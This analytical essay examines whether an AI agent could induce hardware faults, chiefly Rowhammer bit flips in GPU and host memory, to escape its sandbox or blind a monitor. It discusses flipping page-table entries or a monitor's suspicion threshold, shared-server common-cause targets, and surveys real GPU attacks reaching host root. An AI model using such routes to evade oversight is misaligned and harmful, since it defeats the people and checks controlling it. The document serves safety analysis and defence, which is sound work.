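# Whether an AI System Could Induce Hardware Faults to Evade Monitoring

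## The question and the hardware beneath a program

An AI system is software that runs on physical hardware. Programmers normally assume that the hardware carries out every instruction correctly and keeps every stored number until a program changes it. Real hardware occasionally makes errors because charge leaks or particles strike chips, and some kinds of heavy use by one program can alter another program's data. Since the mid-2010s, security researchers have shown that people can use ordinary programs to cause some of these errors deliberately. The question is whether an AI system could do the same to escape the safeguards that monitor and confine it, and how much risk this poses.

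Suppose a company gives an AI agent (a model that can issue commands as well as produce text) the job of repairing software. The model is held in the memory of an accelerator, a chip (usually a GPU) that does most of the model's arithmetic. When the model produces a command, another program runs it inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the command can read, write or contact. The command and its result go into a log. A monitor, in this case a smaller AI model, reads the log and gives each entry a suspicion score. A score above a set threshold, such as 0.8, pauses the agent and alerts a human. To save money, the company runs all of this on one server.

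Every part of that arrangement depends on stored bits. The monitor is a few billion numbers, and its threshold of 0.8 is one more. The log passes through memory on its way to disk, and the sandbox's rules are largely entries in tables that the operating system keeps in memory. If the agent could change the right bits without the operating system's permission, the monitor might score everything as harmless, or the sandbox might no longer confine the agent, even if the safeguards' code contained no mistakes.

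*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes monitoring and intervention tools as common and often considered essential to "safety cases", the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It also lists reliable monitoring of systems that try to evade it as a problem that needs more research. Its discussion of safeguards built into chips, which could certify who is running what and where, assumes trusted hardware. How far anyone can trust hardware depends on how memory works.

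### How memory holds a bit

Nearly every computer uses dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) as its main memory. Each DRAM cell has a capacitor, which can hold a tiny electric charge, and a transistor, which controls access to the capacitor. The cell stores one bit, with the capacitor charged for one value and uncharged for the other. The charge leaks away, so a circuit periodically reads every cell and writes the same value back, a process called refresh.

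Memory cells are arranged in rows, which are grouped into banks. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) gives the layout for GDDR6, the memory common in workstation GPUs. Each bank has roughly 16,000 to 32,000 rows, and each row holds one or two kilobytes. To read even a single number, the memory has to activate the whole row and copy it into a buffer. Refresh commands go out about every 1.9 microseconds, and each one recharges a small share of the rows. Covering all the rows takes about 8,000 or 16,000 commands, so every row is recharged at least once every 16 or 32 milliseconds. HBM, the memory in large data-centre GPUs, is stacked in layers, while GDDR6 lies flat, but the organisation inside each chip is similar.

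Nothing restores a cell's lost charge between refreshes. Activating a row slightly disturbs the rows beside it, and enough activations before the next refresh can flip a bit in a neighbouring row, changing a stored 0 to 1 or the reverse, though no program wrote to it. Bit flips caused by repeatedly activating nearby rows are called Rowhammer. Rowhammer is a difficult security problem because the program responsible never accesses the row that changes, only memory it is allowed to use.

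Many servers have memory with an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the memory can repair or detect some flips. According to Oren Lab's *Fault Attacks*, a university course text on hardware security, ECC can typically correct one wrong bit and detect two, in which case it stops the program or the whole system. An error that ECC detects but cannot repair is called a detected uncorrectable error. Three flips in the same protected group of bits can pass for valid data, causing silent data corruption, a wrong value that no hardware check reports. ECC therefore makes Rowhammer harder but not impossible. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) describes an attack that bypassed ECC on a workstation GPU and gained full administrative control of the host computer.

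### The GPU, its host and the page table

A server with a GPU is in some ways two computers in one box. NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, a guide for GPU programmers, calls the central processor (CPU) and its memory the "host", and the GPU and its memory the "device". Each side has its own DRAM chips, and a fast link connects the two sides. A program always starts on the CPU, which copies data to the GPU, launches functions there and waits for the results. The GPU runs each function as many parallel threads, often millions.

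On the company's server, the agent's weights (the numbers that training produced) are in GPU memory, along with the monitor's weights if the two models share the chip. The log, the sandbox's rules and the operating system are in host memory. Rowhammer acts between neighbouring rows of memory, so a bit flip in GPU memory might corrupt the monitor but cannot by itself alter the log. The GPU would have to spread the damage to host memory, which servers can guard against with an IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of host memory a device such as a GPU can access.

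Within each memory, page tables keep programs apart. A program uses only virtual addresses, which the hardware translates into physical ones using a page table. The table lists the physical blocks of memory ("pages") the program may use and whether it may write to them. Two programs can therefore both use address 1000 and reach different cells. A program that tries to access a page its table does not list gets an error. Only the operating system, or the equivalent trusted software for a GPU, is supposed to edit the table.

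But the page table is itself data in DRAM. Suppose a toy machine has sixteen pages, and an entry in the agent's table points to page 5, or 0101 in binary. Flipping the second bit from the right turns that into 0111, which is page 7. If page 7 happens to hold the monitor's threshold, the agent can now overwrite the threshold with an ordinary write. The hardware doesn't block the write, because it follows the table as it stands. This is why attackers care much more about page tables than about most other data. Seaborn and Dullien (2015) used flips in page tables to give an ordinary program read and write access to all of a real machine's physical memory.

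### Bugs, faults and side channels

Many sandbox escapes exploit software bugs and involve no hardware fault. A software bug is a mistake in a program's instructions, which the hardware carries out correctly. For example, a sandbox might fail to check one kind of file name. Programmers can find a bug by reading the code, fix it by changing the code, and sometimes prove that no bug of a certain kind remains. An agent trying to escape would probably do better to look for a bug first, but hardware faults matter because they can defeat code that has no bugs.

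A random fault is a hardware error whose time and place do not depend on what the software is trying to achieve. *SoK*, a survey of methods for causing faults (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), traces the literature back to a 1975 paper that reported four upsets in 17 years of satellite operation. It also mentions an election in which a cosmic ray led a voting system to count 4,096 extra votes. The size of the error points to a single flipped bit, since flipping one bit of a total stored in binary changes it by a power of two, and 4,096 is 2 to the twelfth power. The bit was hit by chance, and flipping a different one might have added a single vote or crashed the machine.

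An induced fault is a hardware error that software causes. Most of the methods in the survey do not qualify, because they need a person at the machine with a laser, a magnetic coil or control of the power supply. Oren Lab recounts an experiment in which a 50-watt light bulb heated a memory chip until flipped bits broke the isolation inside a Java virtual machine, a software environment meant to keep programs' data separate. An agent running on a server could not do this. Rowhammer is the obvious place to start. Liu and colleagues call it the only completely software-based method, which is a little too strong, since some processors have let software adjust their own supply voltage.

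"Induced" refers to the cause of a fault, whatever the motive. The same survey notes that harmless code can sometimes trigger Rowhammer by accident. These accidental bit flips occur wherever the memory cells are weak, and they threaten a monitor in much the same way as flips caused by cosmic rays. An AI system trying to evade monitoring would need the fault to occur somewhere useful for that purpose.

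A side channel leaks information without changing anything. According to *Security*, a set of lecture slides (Gruss, 2023), observing how a program uses the processor's cache (its small, fast working memory) is not a side channel on its own, but using the observation to work out a secret key is. An agent might conceivably use timing measurements to learn when the monitor is running, which could help it target a fault, but the leak alone could not lower a suspicion score or remove a line from the log.

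### Two routes from a model to the hardware

A model can influence hardware through its own inference or through code it writes. Evidence about one route often has little relevance to the other.

Inference means running a trained model on an input. Engineers write the GPU functions that do this, and the model only supplies numbers. For each new piece of text, the GPU carries out a largely fixed sequence of multiplications and additions on the stored weights. The output affects which piece of text comes next and how long the run lasts, but it does not let the model add an instruction or choose a row of memory to activate repeatedly. Any influence the model has on the hardware, such as on how much power the chip draws, is therefore indirect. A model that only answers questions in a chat window can affect the hardware only through inference, unless a person copies code from the chat and runs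 it.

An agent that writes and runs code is in a very different position, because it could run the same program as a human attacker and the hardware would respond in the same way. Laboratory results from human researchers therefore carry over fairly directly, provided the agent has the access that the researchers had. An agent confined to a machine without a GPU can disturb that machine's memory but not an accelerator's. An agent that helps with machine-learning research may well have permission to run its own GPU code, and Lin and colleagues needed only user-level permission of that kind. If the company runs the agent's commands on a different machine from the model, the agent's code may never share memory with the model or the monitor.

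### Five conditions for evasion

For an AI system to evade monitoring by inducing hardware faults, five things have to hold together:

1. Access to suitable hardware. The system's activity has to reach a component that develops faults under use, with its defences off or beatable. The GPU in the *GPUHammer* experiments had ECC off, which is not an exotic setting: Lin and colleagues note that Amazon's and Google's clouds let customers disable it, and that it can cost speed and memory capacity.

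2. A physical link to the monitor's hardware. For Rowhammer on a GPU, the attacker's data and the victim's have to share a memory bank, which can happen when several users take turns on one chip. Moving the monitor to a separate machine removes most such links, though perhaps not every one. Oren Lab describes Throwhammer, an attack that flipped bits in a server purely through network traffic, on equipment that lets remote computers read and write the server's memory directly.

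3. Enough precision. Liu and colleagues point to the difficulty of getting the target data into a memory location that is vulnerable. Timing and duration matter as well. A flip in main memory lasts until something rewrites the cell, so a monitor that regularly reloads its weights from a clean copy would shed the damage. The precision needed also depends on the aim: crashing a monitor takes far less of it than leaving the monitor running but blind to one particular action.

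4. The skill and inclination to try. Human researchers supplied both in the laboratory attacks. For a model they need separate evidence, because a test in which people ask a model to attack something measures its skill and leaves open what it would do unasked.

5. No alarm in time. The monitor may flag the attack code before it runs. ECC may report errors, the server may crash, or an operator may notice that the monitor has gone quiet.

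Failed attempts matter for that last condition. Suppose each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding undetected and a probability *q* of raising an alarm that stops the agent. Otherwise, nothing happens and the agent can try again. If attempts are independent and unlimited, the chance of success before an alarm is *p*/(*p* + *q*). If *p* is 1 in 1,000 and *q* is 1 in 100, that chance is 1 in 11, or about 9%. A low success rate per attempt is therefore not very reassuring unless alarms are much more likely than successes.

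The evidence has to be judged against all five conditions, and most experiments test only one or two. *GPUHammer* shows that a program with ordinary permissions can flip bits in one model of GPU with GDDR6 memory. But it assumed a victim in the same memory bank, people provided the skill, and there was no AI monitor that might have caught the attempt. Multiplying separate probabilities for the five conditions, as if they were independent, could make the risk look much smaller than it is, because a more skilled model would probably also aim better and set off fewer alarms.

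## What proofs and safety arguments assume about hardware

A mathematical proof can cover every situation a sandbox might face, including those nobody tested, so it is the strongest evidence available that software does what its designers intended. But every such proof relies on the faithful-execution assumption, which is that the hardware carries out programs exactly as written. Less formal safety arguments also rely on this assumption, often without stating it. Proofs are useful for examining it because their premises must be written down.

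### What the seL4 proof establishes

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and permissions. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that its code is functionally correct, meaning that the code always behaves as an abstract specification of the kernel requires. A computer checked every step of the proof, so readers don't have to trust the researchers' reasoning. Later proofs added security properties. One is integrity, which seL4's list of known caveats defines as "no write without authority". Integrity is close to what the company in the opening example would want from its sandbox: the agent cannot change the monitor's memory unless someone has given it permission.

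A toy proof shows where hardware comes in. Take the machine with sixteen pages again, with the agent allowed to write only to page 5 and the monitor's threshold on page 7. The proof needs a mathematical model of memory, and three rules are enough:

- Reading a page leaves every page as it was.
- Writing to a page changes that page and no other.
- The hardware refuses any write to a page that the agent's table does not list.

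Suppose page 7 is intact before the agent's next instruction. If the instruction is a read, page 7 stays intact because reads change nothing. If it is a write, the hardware either blocks it or changes only page 5. So page 7 is intact after one instruction, and repeating the argument shows that it is intact after any number of them. The proof doesn't depend on what the agent is trying to do or how clever it is, which is why such proofs appeal to people who worry about very capable AI.

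According to *RowHammer*, a research review by Mutlu and Kim (2019), reading memory should not change data anywhere, and writing to memory should change data only at the address being written. The toy model assumes both rules, but Rowhammer breaks them. The toy proof is still valid, but its assumptions don't hold for the company's memory.

The seL4 project publishes its premises in *What the Proofs Assume*, and the list is unusually frank. Some entries concern software that the proof leaves out, such as about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. Four concern hardware more directly:

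- The hardware works correctly. Nobody has tampered with it, it behaves as the formal model predicts, and it stays within its operating conditions.
- Only the processor and its memory-management unit, which applies the page tables, access memory directly. Any other device able to do so is absent or well behaved. GPUs normally have this ability.
- Memory behaves in a standard way while the kernel itself is running. The developers proved the conditions they thought necessary for this, but no machine checks that they thought of all of them.
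- The hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak. Only the confidentiality proof needs this premise, and the developers write of it: "We know this not to be the case."

They add that if a cosmic ray changes memory, the proof's predictions no longer apply.

The premise that hardware works correctly rules out Rowhammer, but an operator would have trouble checking that premise because the attack needs no tampering and can work at normal temperature and voltage. A server could pass every routine inspection and still violate the premise as soon as a program reads its memory in an unusual way. The premise about devices matters for AI because most large models run on GPUs. According to the project, the driver software of any such device must be formally verified, which would be a very large job for a modern GPU.

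The proof is still worth having because, as the seL4 developers point out, checking a short list of premises is far less work than checking many thousands of lines of code. The list can also shrink. Klein and colleagues had to assume that the compiler was correct, but later work removed that premise on some processors by verifying the compiled program itself. The developers think some premises about the physical world will always remain, and that people will have to check those by means other than proof.

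### Hardware in proposals for provably safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes extending this kind of assurance to AI systems. In its approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification within the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it doesn't.

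Their definition covers a system's physical components as well as its software, and it requires the world model to include every effect relevant to safety, erring on the side of overestimating what could happen. A world model of the company's server that met this requirement would have to include Rowhammer. But one of their illustrations, an AI that allocates work in a data centre, shows how easily hardware can still end up among the assumptions. Its specification includes protection against break-ins, while its world model already contains "tenant isolation", the separation of customers who share machines, which Rowhammer can break. The illustration is only a few lines long, so this is not a serious flaw, but a full version would need to prove the isolation or justify it in some other way.

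Elsewhere, Dalrymple and colleagues say that people have hacked formally verified systems through the physical properties of hardware, citing a review by Mutlu and Kim. One case in that review is Native Client, a sandbox that checked a program's code before running it. Google researchers escaped the sandbox by using Rowhammer to turn instructions that had passed the check into unsafe ones. Native Client's code checker provided much less than a proof of the whole system, but such a proof would not have helped, because Rowhammer changed the bits after the check.

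Dalrymple and colleagues look for a remedy in an earlier paper, Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023). Tegmark and Omohundro propose that every powerful program carry a machine-checkable proof that it obeys certain rules, and that GPUs refuse to run a program without one. Such proofs may be very hard to find, but they are easy to check; one existing checker is about 300 lines long. They argue that even a superintelligent AI could not do what is provably impossible, but they recognise that security would then rest on the hardware that checks the proofs. The checker's verdict, accept or reject, is a single bit, and flipping it at the right moment would let an unproved program run.

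Tegmark and Omohundro leave most of the hardware questions as open problems. They note that much of computer science assumes a computation can be described independently of the physical hardware it runs on, and they want a way to bound the error in that assumption. They also want proofs that a device with sensors for temperature, electric and magnetic fields, radiation, acceleration and pressure would detect every physically possible attack. The device could erase its cryptographic keys when it detected one. This might work well against someone who opens the case or heats the chip, but the sensors would probably miss Rowhammer, which needs only permitted memory reads. Erasing keys also gives an attacker a way to disable the device, as Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge.

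Another of their examples, a sabotaged chip design, is closer to an induced fault. A rare instruction charges a hidden capacitor until the capacitor opens a back door. A proof about the chip's digital logic might not cover this, because the logic does not include the capacitor. An AI system could trigger such a back door by running ordinary code, but only if a saboteur had built it in and the AI somehow learned about it.

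In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that both proposals promise far more than formal verification can deliver. Dickson compares them with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make the rover fail, but they had no such guarantee against a short circuit or a defective transistor in its computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions to software, which leaves 80% that software verification cannot address. That split is probably a poor guide to data centres, where hardware does not have to survive a landing, but verifying a data centre's software would also provide no guarantee against hardware faults.

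Dickson also asks how anyone could know that a physical machine matches the one in the proof, with the same transistors and no manufacturing defects. This matters for Rowhammer even if the manufacturer is honest, because two memory chips of the same model can have different weak cells.

Much of the rest of Dickson's critique concerns harder problems, such as predicting what a DNA sequence would do to a human body, and those arguments don't carry over well to memory chips. One reader commented that Dickson attacks a more ambitious proposal than the real one, whose near-term goals include machines that nobody can log into without the right credentials. Protecting a monitor's memory is a similarly narrow goal.

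Omohundro replied to Dickson that engineers should design systems to be provably safe from the start, and that physicists understand ordinary matter well enough to model it. Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024) do accept, however, in *Provably Safe AI*, that replacing insecure hardware will be a much larger project than replacing insecure software. In the discussion that followed, Omohundro called the existing fixes for Rowhammer fairly hacky and said a full solution would probably need a formal model of the memory chip's materials and electromagnetic behaviour. Engineers might use this model to identify every dangerous way of accessing memory, then automatically translate programs into equivalent ones that avoid them.

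The main obstacle to this seems to be missing information about chips more than missing physics. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a safety proof could lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. Rowhammer required no such revision. Mutlu and Kim say the team that first described it could not be certain how activating a row disturbs its neighbours, because it could not analyse the chips at the level of individual devices. The team offered three hypotheses, and at least two major manufacturers confirmed all three as potential causes. Manufacturers could therefore perhaps build the model that Omohundro wants, though Dickson's question of whether it would fit every chip that leaves the factory would remain.

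Proofs about software are becoming easier to produce. Tegmark (2025), in a talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, reported that the success rate of automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. As this continues, a growing share of the remaining doubt will be about whether the specification matches the world. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, objects that adding a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model is accurate enough. I think this objection is weaker for memory, because moving the problem to a specific claim about a specific chip makes it much easier to test.

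### A bound on the risk

Write H for "the hardware is faithful", meaning that no hardware error changes anything the safeguards depend on during the period in question. Harm occurs either with H or without it, so

P(harm) = P(harm and H) + P(harm and not H) ≤ P(harm | H) + P(not H).

Proofs and software tests address P(harm | H), the chance of harm if the hardware is faithful. Even a perfect proof that reduced this term to zero would leave the overall chance of harm bounded only by P(not H). H must be defined as the absence of errors that matter. If it meant no errors at all, it would probably be false for any large data centre over a year, and the bound would be useless.

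For random faults, P(not H) is a constant, whatever the agent does, and engineers can estimate it from records. Suppose that 100 particular bits matter on a GPU with 48 GB of memory, which is 3.84 × 10¹¹ bits. A single random flip then hits one of the 100 with probability

100 / (3.84 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

If one random bit in the memory flipped each day, a rate chosen only for illustration, a harmful flip would occur about once every 10.5 million years.

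That figure says nothing about aimed flips. An agent that could hit a useful bit on one attempt in twenty would have a success probability of 0.05 per attempt, about 190 million times higher, with the same memory and the same 100 bits. For induced faults, P(not H) depends on what the AI does. If *r* is the probability of a relevant random fault and *f*(*b*) is the probability that behaviour *b* induces one, then

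P(not H) ≤ *r* + *f*(*b*).

A safety argument that is supposed to hold even if the AI is trying to evade its monitor cannot use the value of *f* for normal behaviour. It has to use the largest value that any behaviour available to the AI could produce:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm | H) + *r* + max *f*(*b*).

The P(harm | H) term needs the same treatment, but a proof like seL4's already provides it, since it covers every sequence of instructions.

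Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula that shows how easy this is to miss. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, they say, an AI that provably meets its specification in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and there are a million steps, that probability is about 37%. The formula holds if ε is an upper limit for the AI in question. But engineers who measured ε while the machine ran ordinary programs would have measured something like *r*, and an AI that was looking for faults could have a much larger ε. The paper similarly notes that a million safe test miles for self-driving cars support a low failure rate only if conditions stay the same, and that human drivers may become more aggressive around the cars once they get used to them.

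Taking the worst behaviour can look far too pessimistic. On vulnerable hardware, some program exists that flips exactly the right bits, and an agent that can run code could in principle write it by luck. If "available" means every program the agent could conceivably write, the maximum may be close to 1 even when nobody knows how to write the successful one. A more realistic bound counts only the behaviours that the AI has the skill to find. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for the most advanced AI models, cites a template for an argument of this general kind, based on a model's inability to carry out serious cyberattacks. However, such a bound needs new evidence about skill for each new model.

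Hardware defences can keep the maximum probability of a bit flip small, however skilled the program is. In one defence that Mutlu and Kim describe, each activation of a row gives each neighbouring row a small random chance of being refreshed. Suppose that chance is 0.001 and a flip takes 50,000 activations, again an illustrative number. The probability that a neighbour is never refreshed during those activations is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²². A cleverer program can't raise that probability, because it doesn't control the random draws. The calculation assumes that the draws are unpredictable and that the disturbance reaches only the rows that can be refreshed this way.

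### When safeguards fail together

Using several copies of a safeguard can also reduce the risk. Dalrymple and colleagues give the standard calculation: if two redundant components each fail with probability at most 1/*n*, and the failures are independent, both fail with probability at most 1/*n*². Suppose the company runs three copies of its monitor and follows the majority, which fails when at least two copies do. If each copy fails independently with probability *p* = 10⁻⁶, the majority fails with probability of about 3*p*², or 3 × 10⁻¹², because there are three possible pairs.

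Suppose that one percent of each copy's failures come from a cause that affects all three, such as a fault in a shared power supply. That cause alone would defeat the majority with probability 0.01 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸, more than 3,000 times the figure for independent failures. Adding copies would barely help, because the shared cause would still contribute 10⁻⁸ with five monitors, even though the probability of independent failures defeating the majority would fall to about 10⁻¹⁷.

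This is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly independent safeguards. An AI system trying to evade monitoring would look for shared causes, so neither the one percent nor *r* + *f*(*b*) is a constant. On the company's single server, the best target might be a page-table entry that gave the system access to all of physical memory. The system could then alter all three monitors, the log and the sandbox's rules, and the shared fraction of such failures would be close to 100%. The obvious response is to separate the safeguards physically.

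The mathematics of building reliable machines from unreliable parts goes back to John von Neumann's 1952 lectures, published in 1956. He showed that majority voting among many copies of a signal can keep a computation reliable if each part fails with a small enough probability and the failures are independent. Tegmark and Omohundro list extending this work from random failure to deliberate attack as an open problem.

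Research on Byzantine fault tolerance already addresses part of the problem of deliberately induced faults. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) assigns no probabilities to faults and allows faulty machines to behave in any way, including sending false messages and colluding. If up to *f* machines may be faulty and machines can't sign their messages, the remaining machines can still reach agreement as long as there are at least 3*f* + 1 machines in total. Four machines can therefore tolerate one faulty machine. This guarantee covers deliberate faults well, but someone still has to justify the value of *f*. If four virtual machines share one physical server and a single bit flip can compromise all four, it isn't safe to assume that at most one will be faulty.

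### Channels that nobody listed

All of these calculations depend on knowing which physical effects to include. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains why that is difficult. Textbook models usually separate an agent from its environment and let the two interact only through a fixed set of actions and observations, much as a player interacts with a video game. A real agent is part of the world it acts on. The company's monitor receives a list of commands, but each command also activates memory rows, draws current and warms a chip, and the monitor itself runs on the same kind of hardware. The agent therefore always has physical effects beyond its official actions. The same is true of any running program, including a spreadsheet, so embeddedness shows only that unlisted channels exist, not whether any of them is useful for evasion.

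Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a superintelligence to discover strategies that no human can currently anticipate, according to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus's (2025) review of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. These strategies would draw on science that people don't yet understand. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to computer security, where defences have to hold in every exotic case that an intelligent adversary might exploit. Applied to hardware, the argument is that guards can block only the channels on their list, the list is incomplete, and a more capable adversary will find more of the missing channels.

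Tegmark and Omohundro offer a more mathematical version of this argument. They say that because computers have finitely many states, any safety property that has no proof can be violated, and a powerful enough AI may find out how. This is right for a finite formal model, because if no violation existed, checking every state would prove the property. But the argument covers only violations within the model. The safety property of the sixteen-page toy machine had a proof, and Rowhammer would violate it anyway. The unlisted-channel argument therefore supports their proposal but also raises a problem for it.

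As a general claim, the argument is hard to test. If every failed escape means only that the adversary was not yet capable enough, and nobody says what level would be enough, no observation could count against it. A testable version would have to specify the AI's skill, its access, the hardware, the time allowed and the expected effect. For example, evaluators could give agents an isolated machine with a physical weakness that appears in no public document, and predict that the best current model will corrupt another program's memory within a week. Running the same test on successive models would show whether more capable models find such weaknesses more often. Rowhammer would be a poor choice because models' training data describes it.

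The history of Rowhammer gives the argument some support. The earliest vulnerable memory modules researchers found dated from 2010, four years before they published the effect. In the five years after publication, according to Mutlu and Kim, researchers demonstrated tens of attacks, including some launched from a neighbouring virtual machine, from a phone app with no permissions and over a network. Researchers therefore understood the mechanism before they knew all the ways to exploit it. Mutlu and Kim expect that other kinds of memory may have similar undiscovered weaknesses.

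But the discoverers tested 129 memory modules on purpose-built equipment with nobody trying to stop them, advantages that a confined agent would lack. An agent looking for a new physical effect on a working server would probably have to run many failed experiments, each with some chance of raising an alarm. Kraus makes a related objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's story of an AI takeover, arguing that intelligence is not the same as power and that each obstacle in the story is also an opportunity for people to strengthen their defences.

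The later attacks also all relied on Rowhammer. They reached memory by many routes, but a memory chip that reliably prevented Rowhammer would have stopped them all, including the ones nobody had thought of. A safety argument doesn't need a complete list of routes if it can establish that the physical effect they all depend on cannot happen. It would still have to consider effects other than Rowhammer, and the unlisted-channel argument still applies to those.

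## Laboratory experiments on memory

Showing that a memory chip prevents Rowhammer requires evidence from real chips, which researchers have been testing since 2014. Most of this work has been on the main memory of ordinary computers. The most relevant results for AI come from five studies published in 2025 and 2026, in which researchers used ordinary programs running on NVIDIA GPUs to flip bits in the GPUs' own memory. In four of the studies, they then reached the host computer's memory. All the GPUs they successfully attacked use GDDR6, and nobody has reported a successful attack on a GPU with HBM.

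### How activating one row disturbs another

A wire runs along each row of DRAM cells. To activate a row, the chip raises the voltage on its wire, which turns on the row's transistors and connects their capacitors to the circuits that read them. Lowering the voltage closes the row again. Neighbouring wires are so close that a voltage swing on one slightly affects the next, where the transistors briefly turn on slightly and a little charge leaks from the capacitors. This electromagnetic coupling is one of the three causes that Mutlu and Kim describe. The other two are stray conductive bridges between parts of the chip and high-energy electrons that escape from one row and affect the next.

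Activating a row once removes far too little charge from a neighbouring row to change a bit, and the next refresh restores the charge. The activation threshold is the smallest number of activations that flips at least one bit in a neighbouring row before the next refresh. This threshold has fallen steeply as manufacturers have packed cells closer together. *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a study of GPU memory, lists reported thresholds of about 139,000 for DDR3, 10,000 for its successor DDR4, and 4,800 for LPDDR4, a low-power type common in phones. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found thresholds between 12,300 and 15,800 for GDDR6 on four models of workstation card.

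In the GPUHammer experiments, Lin and colleagues put the shortest gap between two activations in the same bank at about 45 nanoseconds and measured a full refresh cycle of about 22 milliseconds on their card. A program therefore has time for nearly 500,000 activations before a row is refreshed, about 40 times as many as the weakest GDDR6 cells can withstand. Refreshing somewhat more often would still leave time for more activations than those cells can withstand.

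Manufacturers added a defence called target row refresh (TRR). A small circuit inside the memory chip tracks which rows programs activate most and gives the neighbours of those rows an extra refresh. The circuit can track only a limited number of rows, typically around 16 per bank, and researchers have repeatedly found memory access patterns that evade it. The number of activations needed to flip a bit therefore still matters.

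The threshold is also a poor predictor of how many bits will flip, because it describes only the weakest cell. Among the four cards in the GPUThor tests, the RTX A5000 had the highest threshold and still produced the most flips. Even on that card, the average was less than one flip per row of thousands of bits. A given cell can also usually flip in only one direction, because the disturbance drains charge rather than adding it. An attacker therefore has only scattered weak cells at fixed locations to work with, and has to get valuable data stored in one of them.

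### A decade of attacks on CPU memory

Kim, Daly and colleagues described the effect in 2014. In 2015, Seaborn and Dullien became the first to use it for privilege escalation, in which a program gains permissions that nobody gave it. In 2016, Gruss, Maurice and Mangard caused bit flips from JavaScript, the language that web pages use to run code in a visitor's browser. In 2018, Frigo and colleagues used the graphics unit built into a phone's processor to attack the phone's main memory.

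By then DDR4 memory with TRR was on sale, but in 2020 Frigo and colleagues got past TRR and flipped bits in roughly 30% of the DDR4 modules they tested. In 2022 Jattke and colleagues used a method they called Blacksmith to cause as many as 550,000 flips per gigabyte. Cojocar and colleagues got past the ECC used in server memory on DDR3 in 2019, and Kamadan and colleagues did so on DDR4 servers in 2025. DDR5 added error correction inside the memory chip, but Jattke, Razavi and colleagues still flipped bits in it, in studies published in 2024 and 2026.

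Researchers have also found related effects. In RowPress, published in 2023, a row disturbs its neighbours by staying open for a long time, which takes far fewer activations than Rowhammer. In ColumnDisturb, published in 2025, the disturbance travels along the columns that cells in different rows share. A chip that completely prevented Rowhammer in the narrow sense might still be vulnerable to either one. Anyone arguing that a system is safe should therefore claim that no pattern of reads can change stored data, which is a much stronger claim than that its memory has TRR.

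### The first flips on a separate GPU

None of this showed that a separate GPU card was vulnerable. Reading GPU memory takes about four or five times as long as reading CPU memory, which makes it harder to activate rows rapidly, and GPU memory refreshes more often. NVIDIA also keeps the physical layout of the rows secret.

In 2025, the GPUHammer team at the University of Toronto overcame these obstacles on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. The team found eight bit flips across four memory banks, with at least one in each. The flips were enough to ruin the accuracy of a neural network sharing the card, but error-correcting code (ECC), which was off in the experiment, would have corrected all of them.

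GPUHammer produced only eight flips on one card. That card might have been unusually vulnerable, and so few flips make it hard to hit a particular target. Hu and colleagues tested 25 high-end NVIDIA cards from the Ampere and newer Ada generations and found that nearly all the A6000s among them were vulnerable. Their method produced an average of 129 flips per bank, about 64 times as many as GPUHammer. They also used a flip in the GPU's page table to read and write all of the host's memory, with ECC off, as it is by default on these cards.

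The later GPUThor paper lists GDDRHammer at 94.8 bit flips per bank and 758 per gigabyte, whereas Hu and colleagues report 129 per bank and about 2,000 per gigabyte. The two teams seem to count banks differently, since their figures imply about 8 banks per gigabyte in the GPUThor paper and 16 in Hu and colleagues' paper. That accounts for much of the gap in the per-gigabyte figures, but neither paper explains the difference in flips per bank.

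*GeForge*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, described another 2026 attack and showed that the problem extends to consumer hardware. The attack induced 1,171 flips on the RTX 3060, a common desktop graphics card, and 202 on the A6000, according to Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*. Lin and colleagues put the A6000 result at 2.2 flips per bank, close to GPUHammer's 2.0. GPUHammer found only eight flips in total, so the GeForge team evidently searched far more of the card.

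Wan and colleagues also gained root access to the host, meaning full administrative control, but their presentation specifies that reaching host memory required a machine without an active IOMMU. Tom's Hardware wrongly presents this requirement as an obstacle, reporting that the attack works "even when" the IOMMU is disabled. GDDRHammer has the same requirement. Computers commonly ship with the IOMMU off, according to an article excerpted in Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, so this was not an artificial weakness. Still, an operator could apparently have blocked both attacks on the host by turning the IOMMU on.

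### Taking over the host with the IOMMU on

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), also from the Toronto group, removed that reassurance. The attack gained root access on a machine with an A6000 GPU and a working IOMMU, though ECC was off.

NVIDIA GPUs keep their page tables in GPU memory, where Rowhammer can corrupt them. The researchers corrupted an entry to give their program read and write access to everything on the card, including other programs' data. They used this access to steal cryptographic keys, copy a language model's weights and alter the code of a mathematics library that many AI programs rely on.

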